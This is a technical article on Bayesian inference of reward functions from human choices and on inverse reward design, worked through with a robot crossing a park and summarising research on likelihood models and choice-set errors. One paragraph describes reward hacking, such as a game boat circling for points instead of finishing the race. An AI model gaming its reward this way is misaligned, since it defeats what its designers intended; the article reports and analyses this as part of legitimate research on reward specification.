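# Bayesian Inference of Reward Functions from Human Choices, and Inverse Reward Design

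## Rewards, trajectories and Bayes' rule

Bayesian reward inference is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from their choices. These methods represent what the person wants as a reward function, a rule that gives each course of action a number, with higher numbers for better ones. The learner, usually a program that controls a robot or another artificial agent, observes the person's choices but not the function itself. It treats the choices as noisy evidence and computes a probability for each reward function under consideration. Inverse reward design applies the same reasoning when an engineer has already written a reward function. The learner treats the written function as evidence about what the engineer wants, rather than as the final objective.

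Economists study a closely related problem called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that the two fields developed similar mathematics independently. The largest published application they know of is at Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the estimate improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

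### A robot crosses a park

Suppose a robot has to cross a park from a gate to a kiosk. The park is a grid of cells, some paved and some grassy. Path A takes 6 steps and touches no grass. Path B takes 4 steps and crosses 2 grass cells. The person who sends the robot wants a short trip and may also want to spare the grass, but the robot has no record of how much the grass matters.

The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (here the cells), a set of actions (a step north, south, east or west), transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after each action), a reward function, and a horizon (the number of time steps). In the park, each step always moves the robot one cell in the chosen direction, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action,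 not on how the robot got there. Many authors replace the horizon with a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. For example, "go east until the fence, then north" is a policy. A trajectory, written ξ, is a sequence of states and actions, such as path A listed cell by cell.

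Features, written φ(ξ), are measured properties of a trajectory. The park needs two, the number of steps and the number of grass cells, so φ(A) = (6, 0) and φ(B) = (4, 2). Real problems need more. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described each taxi route through Pittsburgh by 22 counts, which covered the miles driven on each category of road and the number of turns of each kind. A linear reward multiplies every feature by a reward weight and adds up the results, which gives w·φ(ξ). In the park the weight on steps is −1 and the weight on grass is −w:

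reward(ξ) = −(steps) − w × (grass cells)

The weight on steps is fixed at −1, so the unknown w is the number of extra steps the person would accept to spare one cell of grass. To keep the arithmetic simple, w can only be 0, 1 or 2, each with prior probability 1/3.

| w | Probability before any evidence | Reward of path A | Reward of path B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/3 | −6 | −4 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −6 | −6 |
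| 2 | 1/3 | −6 | −8 |

The linear form limits which preferences this table can include. It leaves out a person who doesn't mind one trampled cell but hates to see a whole lawn crossed, unless someone adds a feature for that preference.

### Why anyone infers a reward

In chess, a designer can write down the reward: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw. Most tasks have no such obvious reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng gave the example of driving, where people balance many aims at once and would struggle to say exactly how they trade one off against another.

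Designers also leave things out of reward functions. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who expects her robot to encounter grass and dirt paths. She writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass where possible, but the robot then encounters lava. Because Alice never considered lava, her reward assigns it an arbitrary value, and a robot that maximizes this reward may drive straight into it. The park reward similarly has no term for flower beds or people asleep on the lawn.

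A related failure is reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way the designer did not intend. In one racing game, a boat circled in place to collect points and never finished the race. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the reward is flawed from cases where the agent exploits a bug or a missing constraint in its environment, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. Reward inference mainly helps with flawed rewards, because a better estimate of what people want does not fix a broken simulator. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) adds two more recurring failures, redundant reward terms and rewards that don't match people's preferences. The usual remedy is to watch the agent misbehave, adjust the reward and try again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) conjectures that this can eventually work, but that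 it is slow and requires expertise that many specialists in the task lack.

Many reward functions explain the same behaviour, which makes it difficult to infer the right one. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterized the set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Ziebart and colleagues point out that this set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

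Even exact knowledge of a person's policy leaves part of the reward function undetermined. Suppose a park has 20 cells with 4 actions in each, and the learner knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each cell. A reward function with a separate number for each pair of cell and action has 80 unknowns. The policy supplies only 60 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each cell must add up to one, so 20 numbers remain free, one per cell.

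Rawat and Rust describe the form this freedom takes, which is easy to see without discounting. Suppose every cell s has an arbitrary height h(s), and we add a bonus of h(s′) − h(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Along any route from the gate to the kiosk, the intermediate heights cancel and the total bonus is h(kiosk) − h(gate). We therefore can't tell from routes between these two points whether the bonus exists. If the park is then rebuilt so that a step north from some cell leads somewhere new, the learned reward still includes the old bonus for that cell and action. The heights no longer cancel, and two rewards that led to the same behaviour in the old park may lead to different routes in the new one. The ambiguity therefore causes problems when the agent moves to a new environment, which is where people most want to use a learned reward. Evidence from varied environments helps.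 Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transitions can determine the reward up to a constant.

Assuming that the reward depends only on a short list of features removes most of this freedom, so in the park only w is unknown. But the learner can be wrong about which features belong on the list.

Even with one unknown, a single best estimate leaves out important information. The average of the three possible values of w is 1, and at w = 1 the two paths tie at −6. A robot that stored only this average would treat the paths as equally good. The full table gives a one-in-three chance that path B is better by 2 and an equal chance that path A is better by 2, so the person may care quite a lot which path the robot takes. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), argued for probabilities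 over rewards on similar grounds. In their example, an expert keeps steering back to one state. From there, the next move stays put with probability 0.4 and leads to each of two other states with probability 0.3. The behaviour fits an expert who values the first state, and it also fits one who goes there to reach either of the other two.

Many practical systems keep a single estimate anyway. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a set of methods that developers use to tune language models, among other things. The most common approach fits one reward function to pairwise comparisons by maximum likelihood, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023).

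### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for keeping all the explanations and reweighting them. The prior is the probability distribution over reward weights before the learner counts the evidence, which in the park is 1/3 for each value of w. The likelihood is the probability of the observed choice under each candidate value: how probable is it that a person with w = 2 would pick path A when offered A and B? The posterior is the distribution over weights after the learner has counted that choice. If c stands for the choice,

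P(w | c) = P(c | w) × P(w) / Σ P(c | w′) × P(w′)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all candidate values w′. It is a normalizing constant, there to make the posterior probabilities add up to one.

In the table, a person with w = 0 would give up 2 units of reward by picking path A, and a person with w = 2 would gain 2. Observing that someone picked A therefore shifts probability from w = 0 towards w = 2 under any likelihood that favours better options. The size of the shift depends on how reliably people pick the better option. The usual assumption is a Boltzmann likelihood, in which the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its reward.

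When several choices are independent given the reward, their likelihoods multiply, and the posterior after one choice serves as the prior for the next. The same rule applies to different kinds of evidence. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops, using a separate likelihood for each and one posterior over a shared reward function. The independence assumption can fail, for example when someone repeats their last answer out of habit, and multiplying the likelihoods then overstates the information in their answers.

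The prior matters most where it is zero. If the person would really walk 5 extra steps to spare a cell of grass, no evidence can lead the learner to w = 5, because the list stops at 2. The posterior will instead concentrate on w = 2, with misleadingly little uncertainty. The designer can also use the prior to encode knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known, a prior concentrated near zero when most states probably have negligible reward, and a prior with peaks at both ends of the range when a few states are goals and the rest are worth little.

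### A demonstration, a comparison and a written reward

A person can give evidence about w by walking across the park while the robot watches (a demonstration), pointing to path A or path B on a map (a comparison), or writing "minus the steps, minus the grass cells" into the robot's program (a written reward function). *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all three as choices that differ in the options the person was choosing from.

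In a comparison, the person chooses between two trajectories they are shown, whereas in a demonstration the learner assumes that the person chose from every possible trajectory. A demonstration can therefore be far more informative, but it is also riskier, because the learner can be wrong about which alternatives the person had in mind. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the gain in information with a robot that has to get past a rug, assuming that the person never errs. If the person is shown a path over the rug and a path around it, and chooses the path around, the learner can rule out every reward under which walking on the rug is good. The comparison gives no information about the goal's value, because both paths end at the goal. A demonstration of the path around the rug rules out the same rewards and also those under which the goal is bad, because the person could have gone somewhere else.

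Demonstrations have practical drawbacks that partly offset this. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses comparisons because people find it hard to demonstrate the motion of a many-jointed robot arm or an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and hard to score these behaviours numerically. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, a person in a hurry may cut across the grass but still want a robot to go round it.

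A written reward function needs more interpretation. The designer chose it from all the functions she could have written, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume she did so because it led to good behaviour in the training environment, the setting she had in mind. That behaviour is therefore the evidence about w. If she was thinking of a park with both paving and grass, her number for grass affected the robot's routes, so the learner can treat it as informative about w. If she was thinking of a fully paved square, any number for grass would have produced the same routes, so the one she wrote gives almost no information about w.

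### How the methods developed

The choice model comes from statistics. Zermelo proposed it in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). The model gives each item a positive "worth", and the probability of preferring one item to another is the first item's share of their combined worth. Bradley was interested in taste tests, and his *Paired Comparisons* (1982) describes an early one with roast pork from pigs on three diets, in which one judge preferred the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons and the other judge preferred it in 7 of 10. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same form for choices among any number of options, from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available.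 Machine learning researchers took up the inverse problem decades later, starting with Ng and Russell's algorithms of 2000. Ramachandran and Amir gave it a Bayesian form in 2007, with an exponential likelihood for each of the expert's actions. A year later Ziebart and colleagues applied an exponential model to whole trajectories and fitted it to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers. In 2017 Sadigh and colleagues had a learner generate pairs of trajectories for people to compare, and tested the method on simulated driving and then with real users. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced inverse reward design the same year and tested it on small grid maps with lava.

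## The likelihood of a choice between two trajectories

Suppose the robot shows the person a map with paths A and B, and the person picks A. The usual likelihood for this choice is

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two paths under one candidate value of w. If the rewards are equal, the exponential equals 1 and the probability is 1/2. As R(A) rises above R(B), the exponential shrinks towards 0 and the probability rises towards 1. The rationality coefficient β sets how quickly this happens. Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds in favour of A is β(R(A) − R(B)), so at β = 1 each extra unit of reward for A multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

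If we multiply the top and bottom by exp(βR(A)), we get exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))). This is the Bradley–Terry model with the worth of each trajectory set to exp(βR). Economists call it the logit model. Daniel McFadden worked on the version with many options in the 1960s, and recalls in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) that a problem about the selection of highway routes prompted this work.

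In the park, with β = 1 and the equal prior of 1/3, the numbers are as follows.

| w | R(A) − R(B) | P(A chosen) | Posterior after one choice of A | Posterior after two choices of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.079 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.587 | 0.746 |

Each entry in the fourth column is the probability in the third multiplied by 1/3, then divided by the sum of these products, 0.5. The probability of w = 1 stays at 1/3 after the first choice because the learner had expected A with probability 0.5, the same as the probability of A under w = 1. The learner then leans towards w = 2 and expects A with probability 0.693. A second choice of A therefore lowers the probability of w = 1, under which A still has a probability of only 0.5. If the person picks B the second time, the posterior becomes 0.228, 0.543 and 0.228, so mixed answers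 suggest that the person finds the paths about equally good.

At β = 2, a single choice of A gives the three reward functions posterior probabilities of 0.012, 0.333 and 0.655. The learner draws a stronger conclusion from the same choice than it would at a lower β because it assumes the person chooses more reliably.

### Where the exponential comes from

There are at least three ways to derive the formula, and they rest on different assumptions about people.

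Luce's derivation starts from how choices change when options disappear. Let P_T(i) be the probability that someone picks option i from a full set T, and P_S(i) the probability that they pick it from a smaller set S. Luce's choice axiom requires that

P_S(i) = P_T(i) / Σ P_T(k), summing over the options k in S

so the remaining options keep their relative odds. Luce's argument, as Hamilton and colleagues present it, is that for a simple decision it should not matter whether someone picks an option directly or first narrows the set and then picks from what is left. Now give each option a worth π_i proportional to P_T(i). With only A and B on offer, the axiom gives P(A) = π_A / (π_A + π_B), and setting π = exp(βR) produces the formula.

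The axiom guarantees that such worths exist as long as every option has some chance of being picked, but it does not connect them to steps and grass. The learner also assumes that the logarithm of a path's worth is β times its linear reward. An extra step therefore lowers the odds of a path by the same factor whether the path is short or long.

The axiom fails when some options are near copies of each other. In the standard example, which *Probabilistic Choice Models* (Heckman, 2023) attributes to McFadden, a traveller can go by car or by bus. If the bus company paints half its buses red and half blue, the model treats them as two options and lowers the predicted share of car trips, although the traveller's real choice hasn't changed. The same happens in the park if we add a path B′ that takes 4 steps and crosses two different grass cells. For a person with w = 1, all three paths tie, so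 the predicted probability of A falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Economists often handle this with a nested logit model, which groups similar options and adds a parameter for how closely they are related. As that parameter approaches 1, B and B′ count as a single option and the probability of A returns to 1/2. Comparing two clearly different paths avoids the problem, but using a demonstration does not, because a park contains many nearly identical routes.

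The second derivation assumes that people always pick what looks best to them at that moment, but that their impressions are noisy. The person's impression of path A is R(A) + ε_A, where ε_A is random noise, and likewise for B. Suppose the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that the impression of A is at most x is then

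F_A(x) = exp(−π_A exp(−βx)), with π_A = exp(βR(A))

The person picks A when the impression of B comes out lower. To find the probability of this, we take the density of A's impression at each x, multiply it by the probability that B's impression is below x, and integrate:

P(A chosen) = ∫ F_B(x) F_A′(x) dx

The integrand equals π_A / (π_A + π_B) times the derivative of exp(−(π_A + π_B) exp(−βx)), which rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. The derivative therefore integrates to 1, and the integral equals π_A / (π_A + π_B). Heckman extends the result to any number of options, using the fact that the largest of several independent Gumbel variables also follows a Gumbel distribution.

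In this derivation, a larger β means less noise. The standard deviation of each impression is about 1.28/β, so at β = 1 the person typically misjudges each path by about 1.28 steps.

Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh for why the noise might follow a Gumbel distribution rather than the more familiar normal distribution. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, it approaches a normal distribution, which leads to a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. If it is the largest of many stimuli, it often approaches a Gumbel distribution. People probably don't judge a path across a park by its single strongest stimulus, but this rarely matters, because the two models usually fit data almost equally well. The Gumbel model is more practical because its formula is simple. According to *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009),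 McFadden proved in 1974 that, conversely, the logit formula implies Gumbel noise. This result requires choices among three or more options, since other noise distributions give the same formula for pairs.

The noise can come from outside the person's head. *Choice theory*, a set of lecture slides from the Swiss university EPFL, lists attributes the analyst did not observe, differences in taste and measurement errors as possible sources. If the person picks A because path B has a puddle that the robot has not recorded, they will pick A for the same reason when asked again tomorrow. The two answers are then not independent, so the posterior of 0.746 for w = 2 is too confident.

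Some of the apparent noise in people's choices seems to come from consistent preferences that the reward's features don't capture. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, asked 15 licensed drivers to compare simulated driving trajectories. They first fitted a linear reward with four hand-written features, such as keeping to a lane and avoiding collisions, and then added one feature that a neural network learned from the drivers' answers. The extra feature improved predictions of new choices for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2 to 21%.

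The third derivation, from Jeon and colleagues, models a person who satisfices, which is the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option above some threshold instead of searching for the best. Jeon and colleagues apply this idea on average, requiring the person's expected reward to fall short of the best available reward by ε. Many distributions over choices meet this condition. They select the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most spread-out one, on the grounds that any other would build in further assumptions about the person.

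The calculation is short. We maximize −Σ p(c) log p(c) subject to two conditions: the probabilities add up to one, and Σ p(c)R(c) equals the best reward minus ε. Let β and λ be the multipliers for the reward condition and the sum condition. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero gives

−log p(c) − 1 + βR(c) + λ = 0

so p(c) is proportional to exp(βR(c)). A larger shortfall ε means a smaller β. In the park with w = 2, someone with β = 1 picks the worse path with probability 0.119 and loses 2 units of reward when they do, so ε is 0.238. Someone who chooses at random has β = 0 and ε = 1, and someone who tends to pick the worse path has a negative β.

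In this derivation, the value of β that matches a given ε depends on the reward function, but the Bayesian update uses the same β for every candidate w. If the penalty for grass were 3 steps per cell, path A would be better by 4, and a person with the same shortfall of 0.238 would have β = 0.69. The derivation therefore justifies the exponential form for each w separately, and a shared β is a further assumption. The use of entropy is also open to dispute, since Hamilton and colleagues note that Luce himself doubted whether entropy was applicable to human choice.

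### Shifts, scale and hard constraints

The formula depends only on the difference in rewards, so adding the same constant to every path's total reward, such as the value of reaching the kiosk, changes no probability. Adding a constant to the reward for each step does change the probabilities when the paths differ in length. For example, adding 1 per step raises path A's total by 6 and path B's by 4, so A gains 2 relative to B.

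Scale causes a different ambiguity if the weight on steps is also unknown. A person with β = 1 who counts each step as −1 and each grass cell as −2 would choose between any two paths with the same probabilities as a person with β = 2 who counts them as −0.5 and −1, because doubling β cancels out halving all the weights. The usual solution is to fix one of these quantities. Bierlaire's *Logit with multiple alternatives* sets the scale of the noise to 1. Katz and colleagues leave β out of their formula, which has the same effect, so the overall size of their weights reflects how reliably each driver chose.

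The park example instead fixes the weight on steps at −1, which gives β a meaning of its own. A comparison of A and B still depends only on the product β(2w − 2), so repeating it cannot determine both β and w. If the person compares path A with a paved path of 8 steps, however, the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−2β)) for any w, which equals 0.881 at β = 1 and 0.982 at β = 2. Choices between paved paths therefore give information about β, which makes it possible to learn about w from choices that involve grass.

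As β grows, the likelihood approaches a strict rule that a choice of A means R(A) ≥ R(B). In the park, this means w ≥ 1, so the learner rules out w = 0 completely. For a linear reward with several weights, the condition is w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) ≥ 0. The weights for which this expression is zero form a plane through the origin (a hyperplane when there are more than three weights), and the learner rules out all the weights on one side of it. Jeon and colleagues point out that many methods use this version, which needs no probabilities.

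The drawback of hard constraints is that a single mistaken choice can permanently rule out the true w. For example, a person with w = 0 and β = 1 picks path A by mistake about one time in eight, and a learner that uses hard constraints would then eliminate w = 0. The Boltzmann learner would still give w = 0 a probability of 0.079, and later choices of B can raise it again.

### Why the denominator matters

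The likelihood that a person chooses trajectory A over B is exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))). The denominator sums over the options the person had. It changes with w, so leaving it out changes what the robot learns. Bayes' rule has another denominator, which sums over values of w. It is the same for every w, so a learner can leave it until the end.

Suppose the robot scores path A with only the numerator, exp(βR(A)). Path A crosses no grass, so its reward is −6 and its score is exp(−6β) for every w. The posterior therefore equals the prior, and the robot learns nothing from the person's detour around the grass. The evidence about w is that the person rejected path B, whose reward appears only in the denominator.

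Choices of B have too much influence. Without the denominator, one choice of B at β = 1 gives posterior probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 for w = 0, 1 and 2, compared with the correct 0.587, 0.333 and 0.079. Choices of A have no effect and choices of B push the estimate of w towards 0, so the error is always in the same direction. A person who alternates between the paths probably has w = 1, but this robot will become more and more certain that w = 0, meaning that they don't mind the grass.

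Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, describe a similar failure in which a robot carries a cup. The person shows the robot one angle, and the robot must infer whether they want the cup horizontal or vertical. A perfectly horizontal cup scores −5 under the "horizontal" reward. It scores about −1.57 under the "vertical" reward, which is the worst possible score under that reward but is still higher than −5 because all the "vertical" scores are closer to zero. A robot that ignores the denominator therefore infers that the person wants the cup vertical, and higher values of β make it more certain. The denominator corrects this by comparing each score with the other scores possible under the same reward.

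Hoegerman and Losey also prove that, for a linear reward whose weight vector has length 1, the shortcut is safe only if the possible feature vectors form a sphere centred at zero. Otherwise, the denominator varies with the weights. Such a sphere would be unusual in practice, because features such as the number of steps or grass cells can't be negative.

The denominator has only two terms when there are two options, so there is no reason to leave it out. People are tempted to omit it for demonstrations, where it sums over every trajectory the person could have taken. For a robot arm that moves continuously, the sum becomes an integral that nobody can compute exactly.

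### From two options to many

The formula extends directly to larger sets of options. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon and colleagues build a general recipe around this fact. The first ingredient is the choice set C, which contains everything the person could have done. The second is a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into a robot trajectory, because the reward function only applies to trajectories. The likelihood is

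P(c chosen) = exp(βR(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(βR(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all options c′ in C. With two trajectories on a map, the grounding function changes nothing and we get the original formula back.

Suppose the person gives a demonstration by walking along path A, and the park has one more route, path C, which takes 4 steps and crosses 3 grass cells. The choice set is then A, B and C. At β = 1, the probability of choosing A is 0.063 for w = 0, 0.422 for w = 1 and 0.867 for w = 2, which gives posterior probabilities of 0.047, 0.312 and 0.641 for the same three values. This posterior favours w = 2 more than the one from the comparison did because the person, if they knew of path C, also passed up a route that would attract anyone who didn't mind the grass.

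Corrections need a more elaborate grounding function. Suppose a robot arm is moving a cup and a person pushes the arm away from a laptop. The choice set contains all the pushes the person could have given. A push only changes the arm's position at one moment, so the grounding function has to infer a complete trajectory from it. Jeon and colleagues use the trajectory that stays closest to the original plan while passing through the new position and keeping the same start and end. Their measure of closeness links neighbouring moments, so one push bends the whole motion smoothly. Since all the corrected trajectories end at the same point, corrections provide no information about the value of the goal.

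Switching a robot off does provide such information. The person can press the off button, which grounds to the trajectory so far followed by standing still until the time runs out, or do nothing, which grounds to the trajectory the robot had planned. Suppose the robot has taken one paved step along path B when the person switches it off. Arriving at the kiosk now needs a value, because only one of the two trajectories gets there. If arrival is worth 6 and standing still has a reward of 0, the off trajectory has a reward of −1 and the planned one has a reward of 6 − 4 − 2w. The probability that the person presses the button is 0.047, 0.269 or 0.731 for w = 0, 1 or 2, and the posterior probabilities of those values are 0.045, 0.257 and 0.698. If arrival were worth much more, the same button press would be stronger evidence that the person cares about the grass.

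Some options correspond to more than one trajectory. An instruction to avoid the rug fits every route that goes around it, so Jeon and colleagues ground the instruction to all those routes with equal probability and use their average reward. The choice set also helps the robot interpret an instruction. A robot that stands still obeys an instruction to keep out of the water, but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have told it to do that instead. The same method covers written reward functions, which ground to the behaviour they produce in the training environment.

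The recipe can also miss information. If people are free to push the robot, talk to it or switch it off, their choice to switch it off rather than use another type of feedback is also evidence about the reward. Jeon and colleagues call this a meta-choice and model it with the same formula, with the types of feedback as the options.

### Whole trajectories or single actions

The likelihoods so far assign a probability to a complete trajectory. Ramachandran and Amir's original Bayesian method instead assigns one to each action. In state s, the probability of action a is

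P(a | s) = exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(s, a′))

where the sum covers all the actions a′ available in s. Q\*(s, a) is called the optimal Q-value. It is the total reward, discounted and averaged over chance, that the person can expect if they take action a now and act optimally from then on. The likelihood of a demonstration is the product of these probabilities over all its steps.

The two approaches can give different probabilities because the number of routes that start with an action affects only the trajectory-level model. Suppose path A starts with a step north and path B with a step east. A third route also starts east but then turns onto the pavement, taking 6 steps with no grass. A person with w = 1 considers all three routes equally good. The trajectory-level model gives each route a probability of 1/3, so the person starts north with probability 1/3. The action-level model compares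 only the best route that starts in each direction, and these tie, so it gives north a probability of 1/2.

Action-level likelihoods are a better fit when chance affects the outcome. If a robot slips on wet leaves and ends up on the grass, the person who steered it didn't choose that. The action-level likelihood depends only on the steering, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the transition probabilities cancel out of the posterior. Adding a constant to all the Q-values in one state doesn't change the likelihood, so knowing someone's policy exactly still leaves one number per state undetermined.

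Scoring a single step by its Q-value requires a planner, a program that finds the best behaviour for a given reward. To compare paths A and B, the robot only has to count steps and grass cells and multiply by the weights, but to score the first step east, it has to predict what the person would do next, which depends on w. For w = 0, the best continuation crosses the grass, giving the step a Q-value of −4. For w = 2, the best continuation is the paved detour, and the Q-value is −6. The robot therefore has to plan again for each candidate w. This is easy with three candidates, but standard algorithms try new weights at every iteration, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) notes that they may have to plan thousands of times.

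There are several ways to reduce this cost. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes one that goes back to Ramachandran and Amir, which starts each new plan from the previous one, since a small change in the weights usually changes little about the best behaviour. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) replaces the action-level likelihood with one for preferences between whole demonstrations, which makes inference much faster. Both papers by Bajgar and colleagues reverse the calculation and treat the Q-values as the unknowns. Going from Q-values to rewards takes only one step:

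R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ × (the expected value of the best Q\* in the next state)

For w = 0 and no discounting (γ = 1), the Q-value of going east from the gate is −4 and the best Q-value in the next cell is −3. The difference, −1, is the reward for one paved step, and the robot finds it without planning.

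## Setting the options, the compared quantity and the rationality coefficient

Before a robot can learn from a person's choice, its designer has to decide which options the person was choosing from, what quantity they compared across those options and how reliably they compared them. A mistake in any of these can lead the learner to the wrong w, and observing more choices may only make it more confident in that w.

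### The options the person had

Suppose path A, the paved route, starts behind a hedge and the person has never noticed it. They know only path B and path C, which takes 4 steps and crosses 3 grass cells. The person has w = 2 and takes B because it crosses one fewer grass cell than C. The robot has A and B on its map and assumes the person chose between them, so it infers that they turned down a route with no grass. The table shows the posterior after this one choice, at β = 1, for three assumptions about the options.

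| Options the robot assumes | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B and C (correct) | 0.237 | 0.346 | 0.417 |
| A and B | 0.587 | 0.333 | 0.079 |
| A, B and C | 0.465 | 0.419 | 0.116 |

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they overlooked the cheaper packet next to it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

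If the person picks something outside the assumed set, the robot can detect that its assumption was wrong. Errors are dangerous when the person's choice is in the assumed set. Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on four grids with lava. A simulated person picked the best trajectory from one set, and a simulated robot interpreted it as a choice from another set and planned accordingly. The table shows how much true reward the robot lost compared with a robot given the right set, averaged over 24 trials for each kind of error. "Best trajectory" means the best one in either set.

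| Trajectories the robot assumed | Did the person's set contain the best trajectory? | Average reward lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only some of the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's and more | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the person's and some others | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was 0 in every row, so the error usually made no difference to what the robot did. The average in the last row is large because of a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. The last row is the only case in which the person's choice can be the worst trajectory in the robot's assumed set. When it is, the robot updates directly away from the truth. The hedge example belongs to this case, because a person with w = 2 would rank B below A.

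The first two rows mirror each other, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If the person would pick the same trajectory from either set, swapping the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain. The average loss is therefore zero when every pair of sets is as likely as its swap. This result is only weakly reassuring because it requires errors in both directions to be equally common. A robot with a detailed map will mostly err in one direction, by assuming that people know routes they have never noticed.

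Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set when in doubt, since this makes the disastrous case less likely. In the park, adding C to the robot's options helps, but the robot still favors w = 0. A large set also failed in one of their own tests. The simulated person considered only trajectories that ended at the goal, and so demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot's set included one more trajectory, which avoided the lava but did not end at the goal, so the robot inferred a badly wrong reward and lost 0.666. These results all come from simulations, mostly with randomly drawn sets, so they don't show how often people overlook options in practice. A designer can avoid much of the problem by showing people the options explicitly, as in a comparison.

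### Near copies among the options

A learner can list the right routes and still go wrong because many of them are nearly the same. As we saw, adding path B′, a near copy of B, lowers the predicted probability of A from 0.50 to 0.33 at w = 1.

The copies also change the robot's inference. When the options are A and B, one choice of A gives w = 2 a posterior probability of 0.587. If the robot's map contains ten versions of B, each with 4 steps and 2 grass cells, the same choice gives w = 2 a probability of 0.803, because the person seems to have turned down ten grassy routes instead of one. A more detailed map would therefore make the robot more confident about the person's wishes without any new evidence about them.

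Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing the weight of each trajectory by the amount of similar company it has. Their model, LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), sets

P(ξ) proportional to exp(βR(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

where the sum runs over all the available trajectories ξ′, including ξ itself. The similarity s(ξ, ξ′) is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two feature vectors. It equals 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls, and an automatic procedure chooses it from a sample of trajectories.

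In the park, B and B′ have the same features, so each counts as about half an option. Path A is at a distance of √8 ≈ 2.83 from both. With σ = 1, its similarity to each is 0.018, and the predicted probability of A rises from 0.33 to 0.493. But the correction depends on the choice of features. Two routes on opposite sides of the park count as copies if they have the same numbers of steps and grass cells, unless the designer adds a feature for location.

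Bobu and colleagues tested the model on people recruited online, who chose a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% chose left. Another group saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of this group would choose left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction, although the group had only 37 people. Neither model predicted a slight preference for one of the three right-hand paths.

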